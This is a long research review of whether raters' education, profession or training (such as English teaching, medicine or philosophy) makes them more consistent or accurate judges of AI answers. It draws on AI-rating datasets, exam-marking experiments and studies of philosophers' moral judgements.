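Researchers used PluriHarms, a public dataset in which 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful it would be to answer them. Some scores are hard to explain. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request reworded. If education made such inconsistencies less likely, recruiters could screen raters by education.

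To measure inconsistency, the researchers first had three language models sort the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and kept only the labels on which all three models agreed. They then took each rater and each theme in which that person had scored at least five prompts, and calculated how much the scores varied. For comparison, they drew random sets of the same size from everything the person had rated:

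`inconsistency ratio = variance within one theme / average variance of random sets`

Suppose a rater's scores have a variance of 600 in random sets and 300 among the self-harm prompts. The ratio is 0.5, which the researchers read as a sign that the rater has a fairly stable view about self-harm. If the ratio were close to 1, the scores would vary about as much among the self-harm prompts as in random sets, and the researchers would suspect that the rater had no real view.

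They then used a regression to predict the ratio from the raters' traits, allowing for some people and themes being more erratic than others. It covered 97 raters and 2,216 observations. Each step up the education scale went with a ratio only 0.008 higher, which is less than the standard error of 0.009. Age, income and politics had no clear effect either. The researchers report the same pattern for PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies that records how their values differ, though they describe that result only in words. They conclude that simple screening by such traits won't work, but that small effects remain possible.

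The 95% interval for the education coefficient runs from about −0.010 to 0.026. On a five-step scale, the difference between the most and least educated raters would be between −0.04 and 0.10. Raters typically differ from the average by about 0.09, so education could at best make them more consistent by less than half that amount. This is reasonably good evidence that education doesn't make raters much more consistent, at least by this measure.

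Differences between raters account for only about 11% of the variation that the traits leave unexplained in the regression. Differences between themes account for roughly half, and the remaining 37% belongs to neither. Even a recruiter who could pick out the most consistent people would therefore remove only a small part of the inconsistency, because most of it depends on what people are rating.

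The result is much weaker evidence about credentials than it might seem. The regression uses level of education and not field, so it treats a theologian and a soil scientist the same if both have doctorates. Knowledge of a field would presumably help only in some themes. For example, a psychiatric nurse might be very consistent when rating self-harm but no better than anyone else on financial stability. The regression has no term for a match between a person's training and a theme, so any such benefit would be part of the unexplained 37%.

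The ratio also measures spread, which is not the same as error. Prompts on one theme vary in how harmful they are, and a good rater should score them differently. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this elsewhere in the paper, where they expect careful raters to score a graphic account of children abusing a cat higher than a milder one. But a rater who does so has more variance within the theme, and therefore a worse ratio, than one who gives both prompts 90. The Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau index would give the first rater credit for telling the prompts apart.

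The ratio may reflect strictness as well as consistency. Raters with below-median ratios scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the others. Ghafouri and colleagues take this to mean that unstable raters are more permissive. It may also be that raters who score nearly every dangerous prompt close to 100 have little room to vary within a dangerous theme.

Finally, dividing by each rater's own baseline removes a difference that a credential might predict. If one rater has a variance of 900 in random sets and 810 within a theme, and another has 100 and 90, both have a ratio of 0.9, even though the first rater's scores are far more scattered. The researchers had a good reason for this adjustment, since some people use more of the scale than others, but it would also hide any general tendency of educated raters to give less scattered scores.

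A better test of consistency would check whether education predicts how often raters change their score for an identical reply. PRISM contains some of these repeats, including one rater who scored the same exchange of greetings three times, at 10, 50 and 100. This test would not show whether educated raters are right more often, because that requires trusted answers to compare their scores with.

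### Declared expertise in English

In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026), 73 women aged 20 to 27 each read 48 Reddit comments containing a form of "they" and decided whether it meant a group, a type of person (as in "any expert worth their salt") or one particular individual. For trusted answers, the study used labels that Hartmann had assigned in advance and checked against those of a colleague with expertise in linguistics (kappa = 0.83).

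The participants came from three groups:

| Group | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific crowdworkers who declared expertise in English language | 41 | 68.5% |
| Prolific crowdworkers who did not | 25 | 69.0% |
| Local students with strong results in linguistics classes | 7 | 80.8% |

Declaring expertise made no difference. Hartmann thinks this is more likely because people didn't realize that Prolific's "English language" category meant linguistics than because linguistics is useless for the task. Someone could tick it just for being good at English. The comparison could also have missed a modest advantage, because chance alone could move the gap between the first two groups by about three points in either direction even if everyone in them had equal ability. Differences in ability make that margin wider.

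The third row is only weak evidence that real training works where declared expertise doesn't. With only seven students, their lead over the crowdworkers was not statistically significant (p = 0.104), and the two groups differed in more than training. Hartmann recruited the students locally on the strength of their classwork, which might select for diligence as much as for knowledge, and they worked in a spreadsheet while the crowdworkers used an online survey. Two students had taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, so they already knew something about the subject. But the crowdworkers were native speakers and the students were not, which should have put the students at a disadvantage.

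Hartmann also selected people by performance, first dropping the declared experts and students who scored below chance on comments that required looking up the surrounding discussion, then keeping the more accurate half of the rest. The remaining 20 people averaged 78.5%, but that figure is somewhat inflated because Hartmann chose them partly by their accuracy on the same comments. Only two of the seven students were kept, although students had been the most accurate group. The first cut used just four comments per person, so it may well have removed some good raters.

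Accuracy rose more, to 86.2%, when Hartmann took the most common answer from all 48 declared experts and students. The best language model, Kimi K3, reached 94.5%, and only one person, a student, did better.

Some of the errors arguably came from Hartmann's instructions, which classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural. Many participants marked these words as generic, apparently because they followed the logic of another rule or noticed that the words take a singular verb. Knowing some grammar could therefore lower a rater's score on these items. Hartmann saw merit in the participants' answers and revised the scheme for future work, though counting those answers as correct would have raised the selected group's accuracy by only about one point.

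### PhD students and crowdworkers

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared people whose education differed more. They took one concept, such as negative campaigning or climate security, from each of 14 published political science studies and wrote instructions for deciding whether a text contained it. The three researchers, all PhD students with training in political science, labelled 100 texts for each concept without discussing them. Thirteen language models labelled the same texts. The researchers also recruited 165 crowdworkers, who each labelled 20 texts for one concept.

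They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works with more than two raters. On the seven concepts where the PhD students agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and all but one of the models agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven, the students' average was 0.28, and the same models agreed with them at between 0.29 and 0.44. Crowdworkers consistently agreed with the students less than the students agreed with each other.

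The gap between the PhD students and the crowdworkers could be an effect of education, but Nakamura and colleagues had predicted it on the grounds that crowdworkers have less reason to pay attention. The PhD students had also written the study and prepared the instructions, so they cared about the result and knew what the instructions meant. Either of those could produce the gap even if having a doctorate made no difference.

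The study also offers more direct evidence on specialist credentials, because subject specialists independently labelled some of the texts about climate security and fiscal policy. If specialist knowledge mattered much, the PhD students should have disagreed with the specialists more than with one another. Nakamura and colleagues found no systematic sign of this. The check covered only two concepts, and everyone had written definitions to follow, so it doesn't show that specialists are unnecessary. But it suggests that good general training can be enough when someone else has already defined the concept.

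The wording of the instructions clearly mattered. When the three PhD students labelled whether texts discussed an adversary's domestic politics, their alpha was about 0.27. They then wrote clearer definitions, with explicit rules for mixed cases, and labelled the texts again. Alpha rose to 0.64. Part of the improvement may have come from seeing the texts twice and from having written the new rules themselves. Still, their education was the same in both rounds, and a recruiter who saw only the first round might have concluded that they were poor raters.

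When the students disagreed about a text, the crowdworkers and the models tended to disagree about it too. So at least some of the disagreement came from the texts or the instructions, and hiring better-qualified people would not have removed that part.

### Trained experts and empathy

The strongest evidence for expertise comes from Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*. They sampled 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Three experts scored the conversations on 21 questions from four research frameworks, including how far the supporter validated the person's emotions or gave unsolicited advice. The researchers compared these scores with crowdworkers' scores, using a version of kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement.

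The median kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts (the paper's discussion section gives 0.20 for the second figure, but the median in the full results table is 0.33). If anything, this understates the gap, because the researchers compared the crowd with the median of the three experts' scores, which is less erratic than any one expert's, and averaged the crowd's scores when several people had rated the same conversation. The crowd was also more generous than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions.

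One supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the other person's trouble as something everyone goes through. One crowdworker agreed, but others thought the reply validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more or showed understanding. Overall, in 48% of the conversations the experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the supporter had validated the person's emotions or shown understanding.

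This shows skill only if the experts were right, and their agreement doesn't prove that they were. All three worked on the paper, and their team had devised one of the four frameworks. Two were senior professors of communication, and the third was a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. People who have learned the same theory of empathy tend to notice the same things in a conversation, even if the theory is wrong.

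In one of the four sets of conversations, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies, which gave the researchers some independent evidence. On six of the nine questions in that set, the crowdworkers' scores were closer to these people's ratings than the professors' were, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. The crowdworkers were therefore better than the professors at predicting whether someone would feel understood, though neither group was good at it.

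Kumar and colleagues offer a less favourable explanation: both the crowdworkers and the people seeking support may have inflated their scores out of politeness. Their ratings would then look alike even if they had noticed quite different things. A reply can also be comforting but unhelpful, and an expert might be right to mark it down even if the recipient liked it. To find out whether the expert was right, a researcher would need to know how the recipients were doing some time later.

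In Coyne's terms, agreement with the experts is a suitable standard for the extension role if the developer has adopted their theory. When ratings are used as evidence of how people will react, the natural standard is the recipients' own ratings. A degree in communication would help raters apply the theory, but there is no sign in these data that it helps them predict people's reactions.

It is also unclear how much of the experts' advantage requires a degree. In one of the four sets, the crowdworkers had received up to an hour of training. Kumar and colleagues point out that this didn't close the gap overall. But when judging whether a reply expressed warmth or concern, the trained workers had a kappa of 0.70 with the experts, higher than any pair of experts had with each other. On the other two questions in the set, it was 0.51 and 0.37. Crowdworkers in the set with nine questions never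 got above 0.34. The comparison is rough because the scales and questions were different, but an hour of training looks worth trying.

### How far experts agree with one another

Even if experts are better raters than other people on average, it matters which ones a developer hires if they disagree a lot. Several studies measured how much experts disagree about AI answers. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) had clinicians judge medical answers, and *MATRI* (2026) tested an assistant for maternal health. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) looked at emotional support, and *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) looked at business decisions.

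| Experts | What they judged | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 clinicians | handling of uncertainty in medical answers | kappa 0.47 | *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* |
| 3 medical professionals | correctness of health answers | weighted kappa 0.45 | *MATRI* |
| the same 3 | quality of communication | weighted kappa 0.14 | *MATRI* |
| 2 experts | soothing | weighted kappa 0.80 | *What Users Cannot See* |
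| the same 2 | endorsing | weighted kappa 0.40 | *What Users Cannot See* |
| 16 experts | AI answers on business decisions | mean rank correlation 0.16 | *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making* |

The measures differ and some of the samples are small, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. The two clinicians judged only 50 answers, and the 95% interval for endorsing runs from 0.04 to 0.64. But a shared profession clearly doesn't guarantee similar ratings. The study's author agreed with one of the clinicians on 47 of the 50 answers (a kappa of 0.88). A developer who used that clinician as the standard would have judged the author an excellent rater and the other clinician a mediocre one.

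The medical professionals agreed more about whether an answer was correct than about how well it communicated. This would make sense if medical training supplies facts but leaves tone to personal judgement. The pattern isn't general, though, since the experts on emotional support agreed very well even about a quality as subjective as soothing. Kumar and colleagues' experts agreed best on questions about visible behaviour, such as whether the supporter gave advice or asked the person to say more, and less well on whether the supporter had shown understanding. Agreement may depend as much on how clearly a question defines what to look for as on whether it concerns facts.

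If individual experts disagree, a developer can average several of them. The Spearman–Brown formula gives an estimate of how well the averages of two similar panels would correlate:

`reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k - 1) × r)`

Here k is the number of experts on each panel and r is the typical correlation between two experts. For the business experts, r is about 0.16, so one expert's scores predict another's poorly. The average scores of two panels would correlate at about 0.43 with four experts on each panel and about 0.75 with 16. On questions like these, a developer who hires one expert per item, even a highly paid one, therefore mostly gets that person's opinion.

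Experts also disagree with their own earlier ratings. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts from language research and the IT industry who scored business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. About three months later, the experts scored some of the proposals again. Only 37.5% of these scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. The sample may be very small, since the reported percentages are all multiples of one eighth and could come from as few as eight scores. A one-point shift is small, but it could easily change which of two similar proposals scores higher.

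Lin and colleagues also asked the experts to write down their criteria, then adapted a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to imitate each expert's scoring. When they gave the model an expert's criteria as well as their professional background, it matched the scores less often for seven of the nine experts and more often for only one. The small model may have made poor use of the extra text. But the experts wrote their criteria after scoring, and Lin and colleagues suspect that the criteria were partly rationalisations and that some of the experts' judgement is hard to put into words. If so, someone can be a good judge of answers and still write a poor rubric, and a developer would need to test the two abilities separately.

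### Comparing degree fields

None of these studies compares degree fields on preference data, and no published study seems to. Ghafouri and colleagues had data only on level of education. Hartmann's crowdworkers declared a skill, which may or may not have reflected a degree. The other studies either had no comparison group of laypeople or compared experts with crowdworkers, who differed from them in education, effort and familiarity with the task. So when a recruiter asks for a philosophy or law degree for general rating work, there is no direct evidence that people with that degree choose better between two answers than people with a different one.

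A study of this question could be fairly small. About 50 raters from each field would give it an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in accuracy between two fields, assuming that each person judges 100 gold items and that raters' true accuracies vary by about 8 points around their field's average. Companies that already recruit from hundreds of occupations could find these people easily. The gold items would be harder to prepare because they would have to cover several subjects. If all the items were about law, the lawyers would probably do best, and the developer would learn nothing about how well lawyers rate answers on other subjects.

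## What happens when people from different professions mark the same texts?

Exam researchers have compared people from different fields, though with student essays and not AI answers. *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961), a study for the American testing organisation Educational Testing Service (ETS), reports the grades 53 readers gave to the same 300 essays by first-year college students of widely varying ability. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives.

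### Six professions and 300 essays

The researchers left the grading uncontrolled to learn how people disagree when nobody tells them what to look for. A rater who has to choose the better of two chatbot answers without guidelines is in much the same position.

The readers disagreed a great deal. There were nine possible grades, and 94% of the papers received at least seven of them. No paper received fewer than five. With 53 readers, a few eccentrics could produce a range like that, so the correlations are more informative. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31. If grades roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation r can be converted into the chance that two readers put a random pair of papers in the same order:

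`P(same order) = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π`

For r = 0.31 this gives 60% agreement, compared with 50% by chance. Averages are much more stable. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average grades of two panels of nine such readers would correlate at about 0.80.

More than half of the variation in grades was random or reflected a single reader's preferences. To explain the rest, the researchers used factor analysis, which used the correlations between all 1,378 pairs of readers to find groups whose grades rose and fell together. They found substantial agreement about general merit and, beyond that, five "schools of thought". *Paul B. Diederich?* (Haswell, 2014), a review of Diederich's collected writings, lists the five factors as ideas, mechanics, organisation, wording and flavour. Flavour seems to mean the personal qualities that come through in the writing.

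Factor analysis can find groups by chance. Torgerson and Green (1950), in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, applied a version of it to 20 readers and 38 essays. They also found broad agreement and three weak groups, but warned that the groups might be due to chance. The 1961 study had nearly eight times as many essays, so its groups are more credible.

### How much of the disagreement came from profession

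The readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another. If profession had determined which school of thought a reader belonged to, readers should have agreed best with others in their own profession. The schools must therefore have cut across the professions to a large extent.

A simple model shows how this could happen. If two readers share only a sense of general merit, the correlation between their grades is the product of each reader's correlation with the consensus. If a lawyer's grades correlate at 0.5 with the consensus and an English teacher's at 0.6, two lawyers' grades will correlate at 0.25, and a lawyer's and an English teacher's at 0.30. A distinctively legal taste in essays would raise only the correlation between lawyers. Any such taste among the 1961 readers was too weak to outweigh even the English teachers' slightly closer agreement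 with the consensus.

That small lead could mean that teaching English makes people better judges of writing, or that the lawyers and executives had learned what good writing is from English teachers. Some professions may have leaned towards one school or another, but a recruiter who knew only that a reader was a lawyer could have predicted little about that reader's grades.

Diederich later turned the five factors into a scoring scale with eight weighted criteria. According to Haswell, several scholars of writing, including Haswell, criticised the 1961 study for reducing the reading of essays to a few factors. Haswell now thinks this criticism was partly unfair, because Diederich meant the scale to give teachers who disagreed a common vocabulary, and it was others who used it to grade papers. Rubrics for AI answers raise the same question of whether they should give raters a common vocabulary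 or only produce a score, since the 1961 readers would have weighted ideas and organisation differently.

### Markers with the same training and different backgrounds

The 1961 readers had no common training, but exam boards train their markers and give them a mark scheme. Researchers in England have therefore been able to study whether background still matters after training.

Royal-Dawson and Baird, in *Is Teaching Experience Necessary for Reliable Marking?*, trained 57 people to mark the 2003 national English test for 14-year-olds. All had English degrees, but their teaching and marking experience varied. After two days of training and some feedback on practice papers, each marked the work of the same 98 pupils. The researchers treated the chief marker's marks as correct and compared everyone else's with them. The first three results columns in the table show average correlations with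 the chief marker. The "same level" column shows how often a marker's total put a pupil in the same level as the chief marker's did, out of six levels.

| Group | Markers | Whole test | Shakespeare reading | Shakespeare writing | Same level | Average difference, out of 100 marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English graduates | 17 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 58.7% | 7.0 |
| Trainee teachers | 16 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 61.5% | 6.5 |
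| Teachers new to marking | 15 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 62.7% | 6.1 |
| Experienced markers | 9 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 58.9% | 6.9 |

Teaching experience helped a little with ranking the pupils. On the whole test, both the graduates and the trainees had significantly lower correlations than the experienced markers, but the gaps were small in practice. By the formula above, a typical graduate would put two random pupils in the same order as the chief marker 85% of the time, and a typical experienced marker 87%. The difference came from the two Shakespeare tasks. On the general reading and writing tasks, the groups' correlations did not differ significantly, and neither did their rates of agreement on levels or their average errors in marks. The study had only nine experienced markers, so it could have missed a modest advantage.

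Individual markers differed more than the groups did. Across the whole test, the graduates' correlations ranged from 0.85 to 0.95 and the experienced markers' from 0.90 to 0.94, so the best and worst markers in the two groups were both graduates.

Royal-Dawson and Baird also review earlier work with similar findings. In a 1992 study of a writing test for learners of English, Shohamy, Gordon and Kraemer were among several teams to find that non-teachers who knew the subject marked about as reliably as teachers. In a 1998 study of essays for the Graduate Management Admission Test, an entrance test for business schools, Powers and Kubota found that lay markers without subject knowledge marked about as well as experienced ones. But the experienced markers were not a very demanding standard, because although their reliability estimates ran from 0.79 to 0.96, they gave the same mark out of six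 at most 56% of the time.

### Does the subject of the degree matter?

Every marker in Royal-Dawson and Baird's experiment had an English degree, so the experiment couldn't show whether the degree was necessary. Meadows and Billington (2010) included people from other subjects in *The effect of marker background and training on the quality of marking in GCSE English*. They asked 97 examiners, 81 trainee English teachers, 99 English undergraduates and 82 undergraduates from other disciplines to mark 199 part-scripts from the GCSE, an exam that pupils in England usually take at 16.

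Overall, the four groups were equally accurate. The examiners were more consistent than the undergraduates but no more consistent than the trainee teachers, and some undergraduates marked as well as the best examiners. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing degree subject, and it gives little support to a rule that only people with an English degree should mark English.

The Qualifications and Curriculum Authority (QCA), the public body that was responsible for England's national curriculum tests, reached a less clear conclusion in *Research into marking quality* (2009). The paper describes a 2007 report by Meadows and Billington with the same four groups and the same total of 359 people. In one place, the QCA paper says the study found no justifiable reason to consider background in recruitment. In another, it says that examiners marked more reliably than trainee teachers, who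 marked more reliably than both groups of undergraduates, and concludes that subject knowledge and some teaching experience are important. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless the first is about accuracy and the second about consistency. Even then, the 2010 abstract reports no difference in consistency between examiners and trainees.

QCA's conclusion about subject knowledge is also doubtful. It described the English undergraduates as having high subject knowledge, yet they did worse than the trainees and the examiners. This suggests the difference came from experience of teaching or marking rather than from what people had studied. Some of the examiners' advantage may also come from selection. As Royal-Dawson and Baird note about an earlier study, exam boards invite reliable markers back and drop poor ones, so long-serving markers will be better on average even if nobody improves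 with practice. The same selection could explain why an AI developer's longest-serving raters are its best.

Exam boards still hire largely by background. Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), a guide by England's exams regulator, says most examiners are current or former teachers, with 20 years' teaching on average. AQA (2019), the board that sets about half of these exams, says that teaching experience, examining experience and level of education all affect reliability. This is consistent with the experiments, which did find some effects. But Royal-Dawson and Baird give public trust as another reason for hiring teachers. Newspapers reported complaints in 2005 when non-teachers marked parts of a religious studies exam. Similarly, an AI developer might benefit from telling customers that physicians check its medical answers, whether or not physicians are better raters.

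The type of question makes a much larger difference than the marker's background. QCA cites a study of English reading tests in which the markers were all Australian English teachers. They gave the correct mark between 87% and 99% of the time on questions with tightly specified answers, but between 49% and 62% of the time on open-ended questions.

### Severity and consistency

A marker can be consistently too severe or can mark erratically. Suppose the chief marker gives five scripts 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18. Marker X gives them 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15, and marker Y gives them 13, 9, 17, 13 and 18. X is always three marks too low, so an exam board can correct X's marks by adding three. Y's average matches the chief marker's, but the individual marks are too high on some scripts and too low on others, and no adjustment will correct them.

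Correlation measures only the second kind of error, so X has a perfect correlation with the chief marker. This may explain why Royal-Dawson and Baird's experienced markers ranked the pupils better than the graduates did but were just as far from the chief marker's totals. The experienced markers could have been more consistent than the graduates but less close to the chief marker in severity.

When markers see different scripts, their severity is harder to measure, because a low average could mean a harsh marker or a weak set of scripts. The many-facet Rasch model, which language testers commonly use, estimates both at once. For a rater who scores chatbot answers on several criteria, it can be written as:

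`log(P(score k) / P(score k - 1)) = quality - difficulty - severity - step_k`

Each answer has a quality, each criterion has a difficulty and each rater has a severity. The last term, step_k, is how hard it is to get from a score of k − 1 to k. For example, an answer might have a quality of 1, the criterion a difficulty of 0, and the step from 4 to 5 a value of 0.5. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, the right-hand side is then 1, so a score that is either 4 or 5 will be 5 about 73% of the time. For a severe rater with a severity of 0.5, the right-hand side is 0 and the chance is 50%.

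A computer searches for the values that make the observed scores most probable. This works only if the raters overlap, either by scoring some of the same answers or through a chain of other raters who do. If one rater scores the first 50 answers, another scores the next 50, and nothing connects the two sets, the model can't separate harsh rating from bad answers.

Once it has these values, the model predicts an average score for each rater on each answer, and the researcher can measure consistency by how far the real scores depart from the predictions:

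`misfit = average of ((score given - score expected)² / variance expected)`

If the model predicts a score of 4.2 with a variance of 0.6 and the rater gives 6, that score contributes 1.8²/0.6, or 5.4, to the rater's average. An average near 1 is normal, and a much higher one indicates an erratic rater. A very low average is also suspicious, since it can mean that the rater gives almost everything a middling score.

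Davis (2014) used Rasch analysis to follow experienced teachers as they learned to score a language test. Before they were trained or saw the rubric, their severity and consistency were already typical of working raters, perhaps because they had seen example responses. Training then increased their agreement with one another and with established reference scores, but further scoring experience changed little. Because every rater was an experienced teacher, the study can't show whether people without that background would have scored as well at the start.

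Like the Dawid–Skene model, the Rasch model can't detect a bias that all the raters share. It also normally assigns each rater a single severity across all criteria, which could hide the effect that recruiters hope for. A lawyer might be as lenient as other raters about tone but much harsher about legal mistakes. Researchers can check for this by adding a term for the combination of profession and criterion. If lawyers' extra severity appeared only on legal accuracy, and only for wrong answers, that would be good evidence that their training helped.

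### From essays to chatbot answers

Marking exams is similar to rating AI answers, because in both jobs people read many texts of uneven quality and apply someone else's guidelines. In 2008, England's testing authorities introduced a form of gold item. Markers were given scripts whose agreed marks they couldn't see, and could continue only if their own marks were close enough to the agreed ones. QCA defined the correct mark as the one the most senior marker would have given. This is Coyne's extension role, so the English experiments mainly show that people of different backgrounds can learn to apply an organisation's standard, and they provide much less evidence about who can tell the organisation something it doesn't know.

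When raters compare answers in pairs, their severity cancels out in the Bradley–Terry formula because a severe rater marks both answers down equally. If lawyers are consistently harsher than journalists, this won't affect their comparisons, but it will affect scores from 1 to 7, such as those in Project Lily, if the developer pools them across raters. Inconsistent rating affects the results in both formats.

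Exam researchers have also considered pairwise judging. *Judges' views on pairwise Comparative Judgement and Rank Ordering as alternatives to analytical essay marking* (Walland, 2022) notes that exam boards in England typically award marks for separate features of an essay, and that some critics find narrow, detailed mark schemes unsuited to extended writing. But readers also learn from a mark scheme what to value. A developer who asks raters only which answer is better gives them no such guidance, and they may divide into schools of thought as the 1961 readers did. Correlations in the English experiments were much higher than 0.31, partly because the English test added up marks from many questions.

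Pairs of chatbot answers are probably also harder to judge than pairs of essays, because two answers to one question from the same model are often close in quality, whereas the 1961 essays came from students of widely varying ability.

Markers had little opportunity to use their professional knowledge in any of these studies. Marking a first-year student's essay, for example, rarely requires a lawyer's knowledge of law. The Shakespeare tasks came closest to specialist content, and those were the tasks where teaching experience helped. Royal-Dawson and Baird suggest that these tasks depended on familiarity with the curriculum, and propose a rule for allocating marking. Under their rule, a machine or any trained person can do the marking if the mark scheme can list every acceptable answer. If the scheme has to be vague, the marker should know the subject, and if the question also depends heavily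 on a particular course, the marker should be a teacher of that course.

A developer could adapt this rule by sending answers to professionals only when a rubric can't capture what makes an answer right. The rule is a sensible starting point, but Royal-Dawson and Baird devised it to explain results they had already seen. Meadows and Billington found that certain groups had more trouble marking some items reliably, and that surface features such as the maximum mark didn't predict which items these were. So a developer would probably have to try different groups of raters on a sample of each kind of task.

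Errors are also harder to see in AI text than in student essays. Students who write well often know the subject well too, so a marker who relies on the prose will often be right about the content. A chatbot, however, writes about an invented statute as fluently as a real one. Mechanics, one of the five factors from the 1961 study, hardly varies between chatbot answers, and good wording doesn't guarantee sound ideas. Raters who can check the ideas should therefore have a larger advantage with AI text than such markers had with essays, but only on questions where they know enough to notice the mistakes.

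## Does training in philosophy make people better judges of arguments and moral answers?

Most professional training helps a rater only with questions about that profession. Philosophers claim to be good at judging arguments on any subject, and Irving and Askell thought this skill might carry over from one field to another. If any degree makes people better raters in general, philosophy is a plausible candidate.

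### What philosophers practise

Suppose a chatbot tells the tenant that the landlord may keep the deposit because the lease requires the carpet to be in good condition and the carpet is worn. The argument has a hidden premise, that a worn carpet can't be in good condition. Philosophy students spend a lot of time finding such premises and drawing distinctions, such as between wear and damage. A rater with that habit could see, even without knowing the law, that the answer leaves out the point the dispute depends on.

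Philosophers also practise judging an argument apart from its conclusion, because they regularly have to criticise bad arguments for views they hold. This should make them less prone to rewarding an answer just because they like its conclusion, as a rater who sympathises with tenants might reward any answer that favours tenants.

Some older studies suggest that philosophers reason unusually well. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), cite two of them. Kuhn found in 1991 that philosophy graduate students were much better at evaluating arguments and evidence than several other groups, including schoolteachers. Livengood and colleagues found in 2010 that philosophers did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test. One of its questions asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets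 in 5 minutes. The answer is 5 minutes, but many people think of 100.

These comparisons can't show that studying philosophy improves reasoning, because good reasoners may be more likely to choose the subject. Students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course already score far above the population average on a version of the same test.

### Philosophy majors' test scores

Prinzing and Vazquez (2025), in *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, tried to separate the effect of studying philosophy from the ability of those who choose it. They used surveys of 649,511 American undergraduates, including 4,843 philosophy majors. The students reported their scores on the SAT, a college entrance test, when they started college. Those who graduated between 1994 and 2004 also reported any scores on the GRE, a graduate school entrance test, and the LSAT, a law school entrance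 test that is mostly logic. Students in later cohorts rated their own habits of thought at the start and end of college.

The researchers compared students' final scores after adjusting for their starting scores. If philosophy attracted good reasoners but didn't improve their reasoning, students with the same SAT scores should do equally well on the LSAT whatever they studied.

| Measure at the end of college | Philosophy majors' lead, in standard deviations | Philosophy's rank |
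|---|---|---|
| GRE Verbal | 0.48 | 1st of 57 majors |
| LSAT | 0.35 | 1st of 57 |
| GRE Quantitative | no significant difference | 30th of 57 |
| Self-rated habits of mind, such as curiosity and rigour | 0.24 | 1st of 62 |
| Self-rated openness to other views | 0.21 | 6th of 62 |

Philosophy majors outscored other students with the same SAT scores by 33 points on the GRE Verbal (573 against 540, out of 800) and by about 2 points on the LSAT (157 against 155, out of 180). If scores follow a bell curve, a philosophy major would beat such a student about 63% of the time on the GRE Verbal and 60% on the LSAT. A second method, which weighted students by their estimated probability of choosing philosophy, gave very similar results.

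This is good evidence that philosophy students finish college with better verbal and logical reasoning than their starting scores would predict, but weaker evidence that philosophy is the cause. Prinzing and Vazquez point out that the SAT has no section on logic, so students who were already good at logic at 18 could look as if philosophy had taught them. They also looked for signs that only the best philosophy students take the later tests and found none. But philosophy majors were about three and a half times as likely as others to take the LSAT, and students who have planned on law school for years may prepare more thoroughly for the test.

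Someone who reasons well is equally useful to a recruiter whether they learned to do so at university or before it. Philosophy attracts people who already reason well. Each additional standard deviation on the verbal part of the SAT was associated with 57% higher odds of majoring in philosophy. The full gap between philosophy graduates and others is therefore probably larger than the adjusted figures in the table.

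Even so, the benefit for rating may be small. Suppose accuracy across raters has a standard deviation of about 8 points and a correlation of 0.5 with reasoning scores, though that correlation is probably generous. A lead of 0.35 standard deviations in reasoning would then make philosophy graduates 1.4 points more accurate on average (0.35 × 0.5 × 8). Doubling the lead to allow for prior ability gives 2.8 points. The survey collected no ratings, so the true correlation could be higher or lower.

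### The order of moral cases

Unlike questions on tests such as the LSAT, moral questions put to a chatbot often have no agreed answer. Researchers have therefore tested philosophers' moral judgement indirectly, by checking whether it changes for reasons that shouldn't matter.

Studies of this question usually use the trolley problem. In the Switch case, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In the Push case, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a heavy man into the boxcar's path. People who read Push first tend to judge Switch more harshly than people who read Switch first. The reading order doesn't change how wrong it is to divert the boxcar, so at least some of these judgements must be unreliable.

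Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of cases in varying order to professional philosophers, academics from other fields and people outside academia. The order affected all three groups by similar amounts. Restricting the analysis to philosophers with a PhD and a specialisation or competence in ethics made no difference.

They then asked participants about the doctrine of the double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it. Many philosophers use the doctrine to explain why pushing the man is worse than flipping the switch. Schwitzgebel reports in a blog post, *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), that 62% of the philosophers who read Switch first accepted the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read Push first. When the researchers ordered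 two pairs of cases to sway participants the same way, the figures were 70% and 28%. Among PhDs in ethics, they were 62% and 29%.

Schwitzgebel thinks the order influenced philosophers' verdicts on the cases, and they then chose a principle to justify those verdicts. If he is right, philosophical skill could make ratings harder to check, because a philosopher could write an excellent justification for a score that had other causes. Jeremy Pierce objected in the comments that revising principles to fit one's judgements about cases is a respectable way of doing ethics. Schwitzgebel replied that this method is hard to defend if something as irrelevant as order has such a large influence on the principles.

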